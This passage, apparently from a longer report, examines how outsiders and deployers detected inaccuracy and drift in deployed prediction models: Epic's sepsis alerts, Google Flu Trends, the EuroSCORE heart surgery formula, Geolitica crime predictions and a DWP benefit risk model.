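But the researchers worked for the deployer. Singh chaired the hospital committee that oversaw machine-learning tools, and he became curious about the model in that role, according to a *Wired* account relayed in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Two of his co-authors were nurses, and one of Kamran's co-authors worked in the hospital's quality analytics division. The hospital had also switched off the alert in April 2020, 14 months before the paper appeared, so it had acted well before the public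 learned of the problem.

The other evaluations of this model also involved people who worked for the health systems being studied, because almost nobody else can get access to the patients' records. Ostermayer's co-authors included staff of the county health system that ran the two emergency departments, and Dutta works for the Massachusetts hospital group whose patients he studied.

The case therefore shows only that staff at one deployer found the problem and that the developer did not, or at least did not announce it. Missing outcome data can't explain why other deployers stayed quiet, because each of the 170 customers had its own scores and patient records. At Michigan the scores already existed from routine operation, and the researchers "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Michigan also had a committee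 whose job was to ask about model performance, and researchers who knew how to measure it. Habib and colleagues concluded that hospitals need their own data scientists, which a large university hospital can afford more easily than a small rural one. Reporters at the health news site STAT were examining the same model by September 2021.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, and EHRIntelligence attributed the change to the critical evaluations. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

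The new version is a much better model by most measures. In a 2025 emergency department evaluation, summarised by Dutta and colleagues, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then ran both versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, with the old one running silently in the background. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one from 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with the independent ones. The new version still had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers compared it with clinicians' first orders.

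Michigan was one of the four systems, so the old version's AUC there was at least 0.65 in late 2024 and early 2025, compared with 0.63 in 2018–19. The researchers used a different definition of sepsis the second time, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest a decline.

Several things make the new results look better than a clinician would find them:

- To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta one of 37. Even then, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.
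- The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises ignoring scores from that period. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases.
- Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases are missing from the outcome data.
- Clinicians could already see the new alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, it could help create the label that made it correct.

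Wong and colleagues acknowledge the last of these problems and give two reasons to think it is small. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change after the new version came into use, and clinicians were already receiving alerts from the old one. These are reasonable arguments, but they don't rule the effect out.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the new version silently at nine hospitals for five and a half months in 2024, before anyone decided whether to use it. They then evaluated its scores for 198,494 encounters against each of three definitions of sepsis in official or research use.

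| Definition | Designed for | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by 0.09, with the same model and the same patients. A hospital that used SEP-1 one year and the Adult Sepsis Event definition the next would see what looked like serious drift. Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC week by week, which is a proper test for drift, and found none, although five and a half months is a short time to look. The model's results mostly held up for scores from before clinicians acted, except that the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 with only the scores from before the first lactate order.

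Even the Sepsis-3 definition may put the onset of sepsis at the wrong time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about when they would start treatment in written cases, and their answers differed from the Sepsis-3 onset times.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt. Most evaluations reduce each hospital stay to its highest score. Tuttle's team did this by taking the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. With this method, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

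A nurse on the ward sees a new score every 15 minutes, rather than one per stay, and has to decide whether it means trouble soon. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested, for each hour of a stay after the first two, how well the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six in the per-stay analysis. When they simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it fired, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

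The AUC of 0.62 is probably near the low end of the model's performance. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's general version, which had not been retrained on local patients. Dutta's locally trained version had an AUC of 0.84 when each score was judged over eight hours, and AUCs at the four health systems in the 2026 comparison ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours.

According to Epic's figures in the 2026 comparison, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan paper, and 95 used the new version for live predictions.

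### A study that did show drift

To show drift, researchers need data from at least two periods, with the outcome measured the same way in each. Montana, Nagin, Neil and Sampson (2023) had such data for *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*. They studied risk assessment instruments, which courts and other agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested in future. Their data came from a long-running study of Chicago children of different ages, so they could compare birth cohorts (groups of people born around the same time).

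They trained models on the older cohorts to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger cohorts. From 1995 to 2020, the models consistently overpredicted arrest for the younger people. Changing the type of model or the predictors didn't remove the error. It appeared in every racial group and among the people at highest risk, so it is distinct from racial bias, though both can disadvantage the same person.

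Suppose 40 of every 100 older people with a certain childhood history were arrested, but only 20 of every 100 younger people with the same history were. A model trained on the older group would give a younger person with that history a 40% risk. This is concept drift, and monitoring only the inputs would miss it, as in the vaccine example.

The models predict arrest, which depends on what the police do as well as what people do. They would overpredict if young people were committing fewer offences or if the police were arresting fewer of them. These results alone don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a lot to a judge who reads the score as a measure of danger.

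Montana and colleagues are academics who ran no court's risk tool, so they are outsiders, although they built the models they tested. They showed that a tool of this kind will go wrong if its users leave it alone for long enough, but they did not find one that had already done so. To find out whether its own tool had gone wrong, a court would have to repeat the comparison with its own scores.

The full comparison takes 15 years. A tool trained on the complete records of people born in 1980 could not have existed before 2005, when they turned 25, and people born in 1995 did not turn 25 until 2020. Some error would be visible sooner, as the younger group's first arrests came in below the forecast.

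### What a retrospective validation needs, and how late it comes

The researchers needed little from Epic, and none of the evaluations required the model's code. They needed stored, timestamped scores, patient records good enough to apply a definition of sepsis, approval from an ethics board, and someone able to combine the data. All of these are available within the hospital, but not to a researcher with no hospital connection or a patient who suspects that an alert should have sounded.

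With those materials, researchers can measure how well a model ranks patients, how many cases it misses and how many false alarms it raises, for one place, one period and one definition of the outcome. If the hospital kept its scores from the first day of use, they can also divide the results by period to tell a model that declined from one that was always poor. Wong and colleagues did not do this in 2021. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether the alerts helped patients. The experiment that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend is a better test of that.

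The results also arrive late.

| Evaluation | Version | Last patient data | Published | Full months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Original | 20 October 2019 | 21 June 2021 | 20 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Original | December 2020 | 7 February 2024 | 37 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Revised | 11 March 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 11 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised | 31 August 2024 | 7 April 2026 | 19 |
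| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised | 31 October 2024 | 2 June 2026 | 19 |

Some of the delay comes from journals. Kamran and colleagues submitted their paper in July 2023, when their most recent data were already two and a half years old, and publication took another seven months. The hospital that runs a study doesn't have to wait for publication, because its own analysts see the results first. Dutta and colleagues, who ran the model silently, could give their hospitals an answer before any clinician had seen an alert. Other hospitals with the same software have to wait for the paper or do the comparison themselves.

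## Comparison with official statistics: Google Flu Trends and heart surgery risk scores

Researchers needed a hospital's private records to check Epic's sepsis model. But when a model estimates a quantity that a public body also counts, anyone can check it by comparing the two sets of figures. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, a free website that used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC published its own figure for that share one to two weeks later.

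### How searches became an estimate of doctor visits

The CDC gets its figure from ILINet, a network of about 2,700 clinics and practices. Each week they report how many patients they saw and how many had an influenza-like illness (ILI), a set of symptoms, including high fever, used as a proxy for flu. If the network records 600,000 visits in a week and 15,000 are for ILI, the figure is 2.5%. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that Google published its estimate about a day after the week ended.

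Google's engineers began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States from 2003 to 2007. They compared each count with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 searches that matched best. The model takes Q, the share of all searches that are flu-related, and estimates P, the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, as three Google employees and a CDC scientist explain in Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. In its simplest form the equation is

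$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

Google fitted the constants a and b to past weeks for which it knew both P and Q. Suppose b is 1 and the estimate is 2% when 0.2% of searches are flu-related. If that share doubles to 0.4%, the estimate rises to about 3.9%. The increase is the same whether the extra searches come from people with a fever or from healthy people who have just watched the news.

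Google launched the site in November 2008. *Social media*, a review of new tools for tracking outbreaks, reports an early claim that Flu Trends was 97% accurate when compared with CDC data.

### Swine flu in 2009 and the winter of 2012–13

In late April 2009, doctors detected a new strain of flu, H1N1 or "swine flu", in an outbreak in Queens, New York. Visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) jumped across much of the country, but Google's national estimate stayed below the normal seasonal level from May to August. In New York City, ILI accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the worst week, while Google's highest estimate for New York was 1.4%. Local health officials saw almost immediately that Google's estimates disagreed with their own counts.

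Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009, about five months after the outbreak began. Cook and her colleagues describe this as a planned annual update. They found that 48% of the search volume in the original model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and that people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. The new model used about 160 search terms and relied mainly on searches for flu symptoms. For the spring wave, the correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.29 for the old model and 0.95 for the new one. Google had trained the new model on data from that wave, so the 0.95 is not evidence that it would have caught the outbreak as it happened.

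The new model tracked the autumn wave well but erred in the opposite direction in the winter of 2012–13. Olson and colleagues, some of whom worked at New York City's health department, compared both models with the CDC's national figures. The last column of the table compares total ILI visits above the level expected without an epidemic, over the whole period.

| Period | Model in use | CDC peak | Google peak | Google's excess as a multiple of the CDC's |
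|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | Updated | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

The public learned of the 2012–13 error in February 2013, when a news report in *Nature* compared Google's estimates with the CDC's. It described Google's peak as almost double the CDC's, and Google would not comment. Other accounts say "more than double". The two descriptions are compatible. Google's peak was 74% above the CDC's but came three weeks later, so the gap in a single week could be larger once the CDC's figure had begun to fall.

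*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, *Science*, 2014) found that Google's estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the 2011–12 season it was more than 50% too high. Anyone who compared Google's estimates with the official figures could have seen this by the spring of 2012, but few people heard of it until a year later.

Google revised the model again in October 2013, but a preliminary analysis by Lazer's team suggested that the problem remained, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. Google added CDC data to the model in October 2014. In August 2015 it closed the public site and began sending its search data to researchers instead. Google said the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy, according to Comstock's *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*.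 Lazer's team saw a pattern of the model "performing well for two to three years and then failing significantly", in an article excerpted by Price (2015), *What We Can Learn From the Epic Failure of Google Flu Trends*.

### Old data as a competitor

High correlations made both failures hard to see, because correlation measures whether two series move together, not whether their levels match. If the CDC reported 2%, 4% and 6% in successive weeks while a model estimated 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates explained 91% of the variation in the CDC's national figures during the spring 2009 wave, which the model missed, and 90% during the winter when it overestimated flu. Cook and her colleagues had concluded that both models "performed well" during the pandemic, partly because of such correlations.

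Lazer and colleagues used two better tests. The first compares the model with a lagged baseline, a forecast made only from old values of the quantity itself. Flu usually rises and falls over many weeks, so the CDC's figure from two weeks ago is a decent estimate of today's. If a model is no more accurate than that estimate, its extra data add nothing. The second test is whether last week's error predicts this week's. Chance errors would show no such pattern. If errors tend to persist, the model is leaving out information its operator already has.

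This example uses an invented flu season in which the CDC's figures take two weeks to arrive. Values are percentages of doctor visits, and errors are in percentage points.

| Week | CDC figure | Search model | Model's error | CDC figure from two weeks earlier | Model minus its error two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | +0.4 | | |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | +0.5 | | |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | +0.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
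| 4 | 3.0 | 3.9 | +0.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.4 | +1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | +1.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | +0.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

From week 3 to week 8, the search model misses the CDC figure by 0.92 points on average. The two-week-old CDC figure misses by 0.55, so the model fails the first test. It also fails the second, because the correlation between each week's error and the next week's is 0.83. An operator who noticed this correlation could subtract the latest known error from each new estimate, as in the last column, which would reduce the average miss to 0.25. In this example, the search data are useful only when combined with the official count.

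A projection from CDC data that allowed for the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the projection with Google's estimates made the error 52% smaller than Google's alone. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better projection than Google did. Google's errors also persisted from week to week and varied with the season. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the model "could have largely healed itself" by using this information.

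Google could have run both tests. The CDC's figures were public, Google had used them to build the model, and the arithmetic could be done in a spreadsheet. Google's closing announcement, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), says that the team had improved its models by comparing predictions with real flu cases. Nobody outside the company knows what else it checked, but the 2011 paper by Google's staff reports correlations and average errors without comparing the model with a lagged baseline. Goel and colleagues had published such a comparison in 2010 and found that Google's model was not much more accurate than a fairly simple projection from CDC data.

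### Why the estimates ran high

When Google revised the model in October 2013, it assumed that news coverage had caused the overestimates. The 2012–13 season was early and severe, New York's governor declared a public health emergency in January, and many healthy people presumably searched for flu. This probably explains part of the peak in the estimates, but not why they were already too high in 2011–12.

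Lazer and colleagues add that the same model had coped with earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. But Google had trained the updated model on data that included the bird flu winter and the first months of swine flu. This weakens the argument, because the selection process would have favoured searches that didn't jump during those scares. The model's good record in the autumn of 2009, after training had ended, is better evidence that it could cope with a scare.

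Lazer's team thought that changes to Google's search service were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone with a cold might then click on a suggestion about flu, adding a flu search even though they didn't have flu. The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, also rose and fell with the model's errors.

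This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published its list of search terms, so Lazer and colleagues had to look for similar ones with Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches whose volume rises and falls with a given data series. Google also changed its search service constantly, with 86 changes reported in June and July 2012 alone, so almost any error would come shortly after some change. If the explanation is right, Google's own engineers caused the drift, and the company had better information than anyone about when it happened.

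The last possible cause is overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that don't recur. Google searched 50 million terms for matches to only 1,152 data points. If one unrelated term in 100,000 matched well by luck, 500 would do so. The engineers found and removed some, such as searches about high school basketball, which is played during flu season. Other winter searches may have remained, in which case the model was partly detecting winter rather than flu.

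Cook and her colleagues replied to this worry by saying that they had held back one season of data and that the model matched it about as well as the rest. But that season was an ordinary winter, so a model that detected winter rather than flu would also have matched it. The original model explained 91% of the variation in the CDC's national figures during the training period but 64% once it was in live use. For New York, the drop was from 89% to 3%.

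Overfitting seems a good explanation for the model's failure in the spring of 2009, when flu arrived out of season. That failure could also have been drift, because people's searches changed during the pandemic, but the model may never have worked outside a normal winter. The overestimates from 2011 look much more like drift, since overfitting alone would not explain why they began after a season in which the updated model had closely matched the CDC's national figures.

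### Heart surgery that became safer

EuroSCORE, the European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation, is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Its developers collected data in eight European countries between September and December 1995, and the database eventually covered 13,302 patients, according to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*. The logistic version, which followed in 2003, calculates the risk as

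$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

The x values describe the patient and the operation, such as age, kidney function and whether it is an emergency. Each β is a weight learned from the 1995 patients, and β₀ sets the risk for someone with no risk factors. Surgeons can use the predicted risk to advise a patient, and auditors can add up the risks of a hospital's patients to work out how many deaths to expect there.

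If surgery becomes safer, the true β₀ falls, but the formula still uses the old value. If better care halves every patient's odds of dying, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% now has a true risk of about 2.6%. The AUC stays the same, as in the earlier ovarian tumour example.

Surgeons in north-west England reported early on that the predictions were too high. *The logistic EuroSCORE in cardiac surgery* (Bhatti, Grayson and colleagues, 2006) examined all 9,995 heart operations at the region's public hospitals between April 2002 and March 2004. The formula predicted that 5.7% of the patients would die, and 3.3% did. The paper advised recalibrating the formula before anyone used it "to gain reassurance about outcomes".

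Data from a national registry later showed that the gap was growing. Surgical units in Britain report their operations and deaths to this registry whether or not anyone is testing a formula. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) used records of 317,292 operations in England and Wales from April 2001 to March 2011. Over that period, the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so an auditor who watched only that measure would have found nothing wrong.

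The mix of operations changed over the decade, which makes the overall figures harder to interpret. *Coronary artery bypass surgery in the UK, trends in activity and outcomes* (Ohri, Benedetto and colleagues, 2021) gives yearly figures (April to March) for bypass surgery done on its own.

| Year | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002/03 | 3.80% | 2.11% | 1.8 |
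| 2003/04 | 4.13% | 2.20% | 1.9 |
| 2004/05 | 4.16% | 2.20% | 1.9 |
| 2005/06 | 4.24% | 1.84% | 2.3 |
| 2006/07 | 4.60% | 2.01% | 2.3 |
| 2007/08 | 4.64% | 1.59% | 2.9 |
| 2008/09 | 4.59% | 1.74% | 2.6 |
| 2009/10 | 4.70% | 1.83% | 2.6 |
| 2010/11 | 4.76% | 1.75% | 2.7 |
| 2011/12 | 4.83% | 1.54% | 3.1 |
| 2012/13 | 5.07% | 1.46% | 3.5 |
| 2013/14 | 4.98% | 1.60% | 3.1 |
| 2014/15 | 4.89% | 1.24% | 3.9 |
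| 2015/16 | 4.58% | 1.04% | 4.4 |

The formula predicted about 690 deaths among the 15,078 patients in the last year, and about 157 died. The same formula became steadily less accurate for the same operation in the same country, which is clear evidence of drift. Drift during the series doesn't explain the gap in the first row. The formula may have been accurate for British patients in 1995 and become less accurate before the series begins, or it may never have suited them.

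An inflated prediction can hide a hospital's poor results. Suppose a hospital did 1,000 typical bypass operations in 2015/16 and 30 patients died. The formula would have predicted 46 deaths, so the hospital would appear to be doing well, although only about 10 patients would have died at the national rate. Ohri and colleagues note that the national audit recalibrated the scores to deal with this.

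Most of the people who noticed were users of the formula. Ben Bridgewater, a surgeon in Manchester, co-wrote both the 2006 and the 2012 papers and represented the surgeons' professional society on the group that defined the national audit. The developers responded with a new version, EuroSCORE II, in 2012, six years after the warning from north-west England. They based it on 22,381 patients in 43 countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*.

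The replacement, EuroSCORE II, also needs checking. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, a Dutch registry study, found that it consistently overestimated deaths between 2013 and 2019. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found that it underestimated deaths at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level, where 7.9% of patients died and the formula had predicted 3.1%. It did so in every year from 2019 to 2025, with no significant trend, so it seems to have fitted that hospital badly from the start.

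*Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) recommended refitting heart surgery risk formulas periodically or updating them continuously as new records arrive, both of which require someone to keep recording deaths. Lowering the intercept β₀ alone isn't enough, because the weights on some risk factors, such as poor heart function, had also fallen, while others had stayed about the same.

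### The count has to continue

A model that closely matches an official count can make the count seem unnecessary. By the end of 2009, Google's updated model explained 98% of the variation in the CDC's national figures for that flu season, and it was faster and free to use. Suppose the government had closed ILINet, the source of the CDC's figures, in the summer of 2012 to save money. Google's estimate of 10.6% for the following winter would have been the only national figure of its kind, and Google would have had no new data for its annual updates. Google's model rated that season by far the most severe in more than a decade, while the CDC rated it "moderately severe".

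The comparison also needs a large number of operations. By 2015/16 the average British heart surgeon did 74 bypass operations a year. If EuroSCORE's prediction of 4.58% had been right, such a surgeon would expect three or four deaths, but would still have about a one in seven chance of seeing one or none. One good year is therefore weak evidence about the formula. Across the 15,000 operations in the national registry, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for such a low death rate.

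Official figures can also be wrong. ILINet counts doctor visits, so it rises when worried people with mild symptoms seek care, which Cook and her colleagues suggest happened early in the 2009 pandemic. It is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on search terms and has different weaknesses, so comparing it with Google Flu Trends can reveal a problem even when neither is exactly right.

Official figures help only if someone compares them with the model's output. The CDC published flu figures every week, yet about 18 months passed between the start of Google's long run of overestimates and the report in *Nature*. Many models can't be checked this way, because no agency counts outcomes such as the sepsis cases a particular hospital missed or the loans that rejected applicants would have repaid.

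## Investigations by journalists

When no agency publishes the outcomes, reporters who want to test a model have to find the predictions and outcomes themselves or build a substitute.

### A sepsis model rebuilt and run for a decade

STAT reporter Casey Ross interviewed employees at several health systems that used Epic's algorithms, according to Duke AI Health, a research centre at Duke University. He then worked with three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to investigate whether a sepsis model that works when new still works years later.

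Yang, Karstens and colleagues could not test the commercial products because neither Epic nor Dascena, another company with a sepsis model, had made its code public. Both companies had disclosed what kinds of information their models used, however. *AI Gone Astray*, the technical supplement to STAT's article, explained in March 2022 how the team built stand-ins from those lists. They used MIMIC-IV, a research database of more than 50,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. Anyone who completes a certification course can use it.

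Each stand-in model used 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later. Dascena's list of inputs had only six vital signs and the patient's age. Epic's had more than 40 items, including laboratory results, medication orders and diagnoses. For each list, the researchers trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in sequence.

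They first pooled patients from all years and split them at random into training and test groups, as developers often do. Then they trained new models only on patients from 2008–10 and tested them, unchanged, on other patients from those years and on all patients from each later period. The table shows the AUCs, averaged over three runs.

| Inputs and type of model | Random split, all years | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
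|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, neural network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic, logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena, neural network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
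| Dascena, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs fell from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than chance. The random split did not reveal this decline. The model that declined most scored highest on that split, because its training data included patients from every period.

A change in diagnosis codes caused most of the neural network's collapse. In October 2015 the hospital moved to the new edition of the codes, which a model trained on the old ones could not use. When the researchers removed the nine diagnoses that depended on codes and retrained the network, it ended the decade at 0.671. The change does not explain the decline of the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 with or without the codes.

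Yang and colleagues also found that doctors were taking fewer samples for laboratory culture early in a patient's stay. Swabs to screen for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86% between the first period and the last. The researchers dated the onset of sepsis partly by when staff took such samples, and the average recorded onset moved from nine hours into the stay to twelve. Some of the decay may therefore reflect a change in how the hospital recorded sepsis.

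Clinicians told the team that hospital mergers might have changed the mix of patients and the sampling habits. *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022), a blog post for the Mayo Clinic's technology arm, presents mergers as an established cause and names the 2019 merger with Lahey Health. That merger came too late to explain the fall, most of which had happened by 2016.

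The neural network with Dascena's inputs held up best, losing less than 0.02. Hospitals measure heart rate and temperature in much the same way from one decade to the next, but their use of diagnosis codes changes. Still, the logistic regression with the same inputs lost nearly 0.05.

These results show drift, since the researchers tested the same models at the same hospital in four successive periods. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that any hospital's copy of Epic's model decayed, and that a hospital might have retrained its model during that time. They also couldn't find some of Epic's inputs in the database. Wong and colleagues described Epic's original model as a form of logistic regression, so the model that ended at 0.626 is a closer stand-in than the one that ended at 0.525.

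Public coverage of the findings left out much of this caution. STAT reported in its headline that subtle shifts in data sent "popular algorithms reeling", and MIT News repeated the claim that such shifts could make the accuracy of popular algorithms plummet. A commentary from the American Council on Science and Health did point out that the team had not used Epic's exact algorithm.

Halamka and Cerrato relay a proposal from Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, that each model should come with a stated rate of decay and a retraining schedule, such as every eight months. This would suit the slow decline of the logistic regressions, but it would have been less useful against the change of codes, whose damage began on one particular day. A hospital that retrained every eight months could have run the broken model for most of that time.

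### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, which was called PredPol until 2021, sold police departments daily predictions of where and when crimes would occur. Each prediction named a type of crime, a shift of about 11 hours and an area of roughly 500 by 500 feet. The company said that sending an officer to the area would deter the crime. If so, a successful patrol would make a correct prediction look wrong, just as successful treatment can make a correct hospital alert look wrong. A fair test therefore needs predictions that the police did not act on.

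The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, with the crimes people reported to the police there. The predictions ran from February to December 2018, and the police had ignored nearly all of them. The analysis left out the 129 predictions for which an officer had visited the predicted box, and widened the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

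| | Predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes matched by a prediction | Predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | under 0.5% |

The percentages in the last column look worse than they are because the software made 70 times as many predictions as there were crimes. Even if it had predicted each of the 336 crimes once, only 1.4% of its predictions would have come true. The share of crimes it predicted, 10%, is more informative but has to be compared with a baseline.

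Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 boxes of the size The Markup used. The software made about 19 predictions a day for robbery and assault. Boxes placed at random would have matched roughly 2% of those crimes, while the software predicted 14%. For burglary, random boxes would have matched about 3% and the software predicted 7%, which was only eight burglaries. The Markup concluded that the predictions were slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", which seems fair for burglary but harsh for robbery and assault.

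Random boxes are a weak baseline, however, because crime clusters. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half the reported incidents happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A map of last year's robberies might have done as well as the software, much as old CDC data did as well as Google Flu Trends, but The Markup didn't run that comparison. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers often felt they could make predictions similar to the software's from experience.

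The Markup could not show drift because its data covered only one ten-month period, and the software may never have suited the city it studied, which had few crimes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that when Elgin complained, Geolitica warned that the product might not be very effective in places with little crime. The outcome data were also incomplete. According to a 2019 federal report, only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, so some of the "wrong" predictions may have matched unreported crimes.

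The Markup sent its draft method and questions to Geolitica, which was about to close and didn't respond. SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the company's code for predicting crime and so had not considered the code's accuracy.

The Markup published its findings in October 2023, nearly five years after the last prediction in the data. By then Plainfield had dropped the software, after agreeing to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second. Captain David Guarino said the department had hardly used it, if at all, and had concerns about its accuracy. Staff therefore had doubts before any reporter did, but nobody seems to have measured the error rate before The Markup.

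### Housing benefit reviews in Britain

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes in Britain pay their rent. Local councils pay it under rules set by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). An award becomes wrong when a claimant's circumstances change and the council doesn't find out. The DWP built a model that estimates the probability of such a change for every claim, and from October 2020 it funded councils to review the claims with the highest scores.

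DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, justified the scheme with a 2019 pilot at 16 councils, in which reviews changed the award in 64% of high-risk cases and 22% of medium-risk cases. In June 2024 The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported rates in actual use of 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained the figures from the department under freedom of information law.

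The figures are consistent. The Guardian put the cost of reviews that changed nothing at £4.4 million, and the department paid councils £21.43 per review, which implies about 205,000 reviews. The Guardian's description of the model as "almost half as effective" as predicted is imprecise, because the actual figure of 37% is 58% of the predicted 64%.

The Guardian also said that the tool does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. However, DWP's *Appendix A*, a set of answers for councils, describes logistic equations that estimate how likely a claim is to be reduced, based on facts such as the claimant's age, savings and type of tenancy. The risk scores probably come from equations like these, which would make the tool an ordinary statistical prediction model.

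None of this establishes drift. The rate dropped between the pilot and the first year of use and then stayed flat, for several possible reasons. The pilot's high-risk group may have been narrower than the 200,000 claims councils had to review nationally. If one in three of those claims resembled the pilot's high-risk cases and the rest its medium-risk cases, the rate would be 36% even if the model worked as well as it had in the pilot. The list also keeps claims that a council has recently reviewed, and a second review soon after the first rarely finds anything. Drift is also possible, because the pandemic began between the pilot and the launch, and many claimants were moving to another benefit, Universal Credit.

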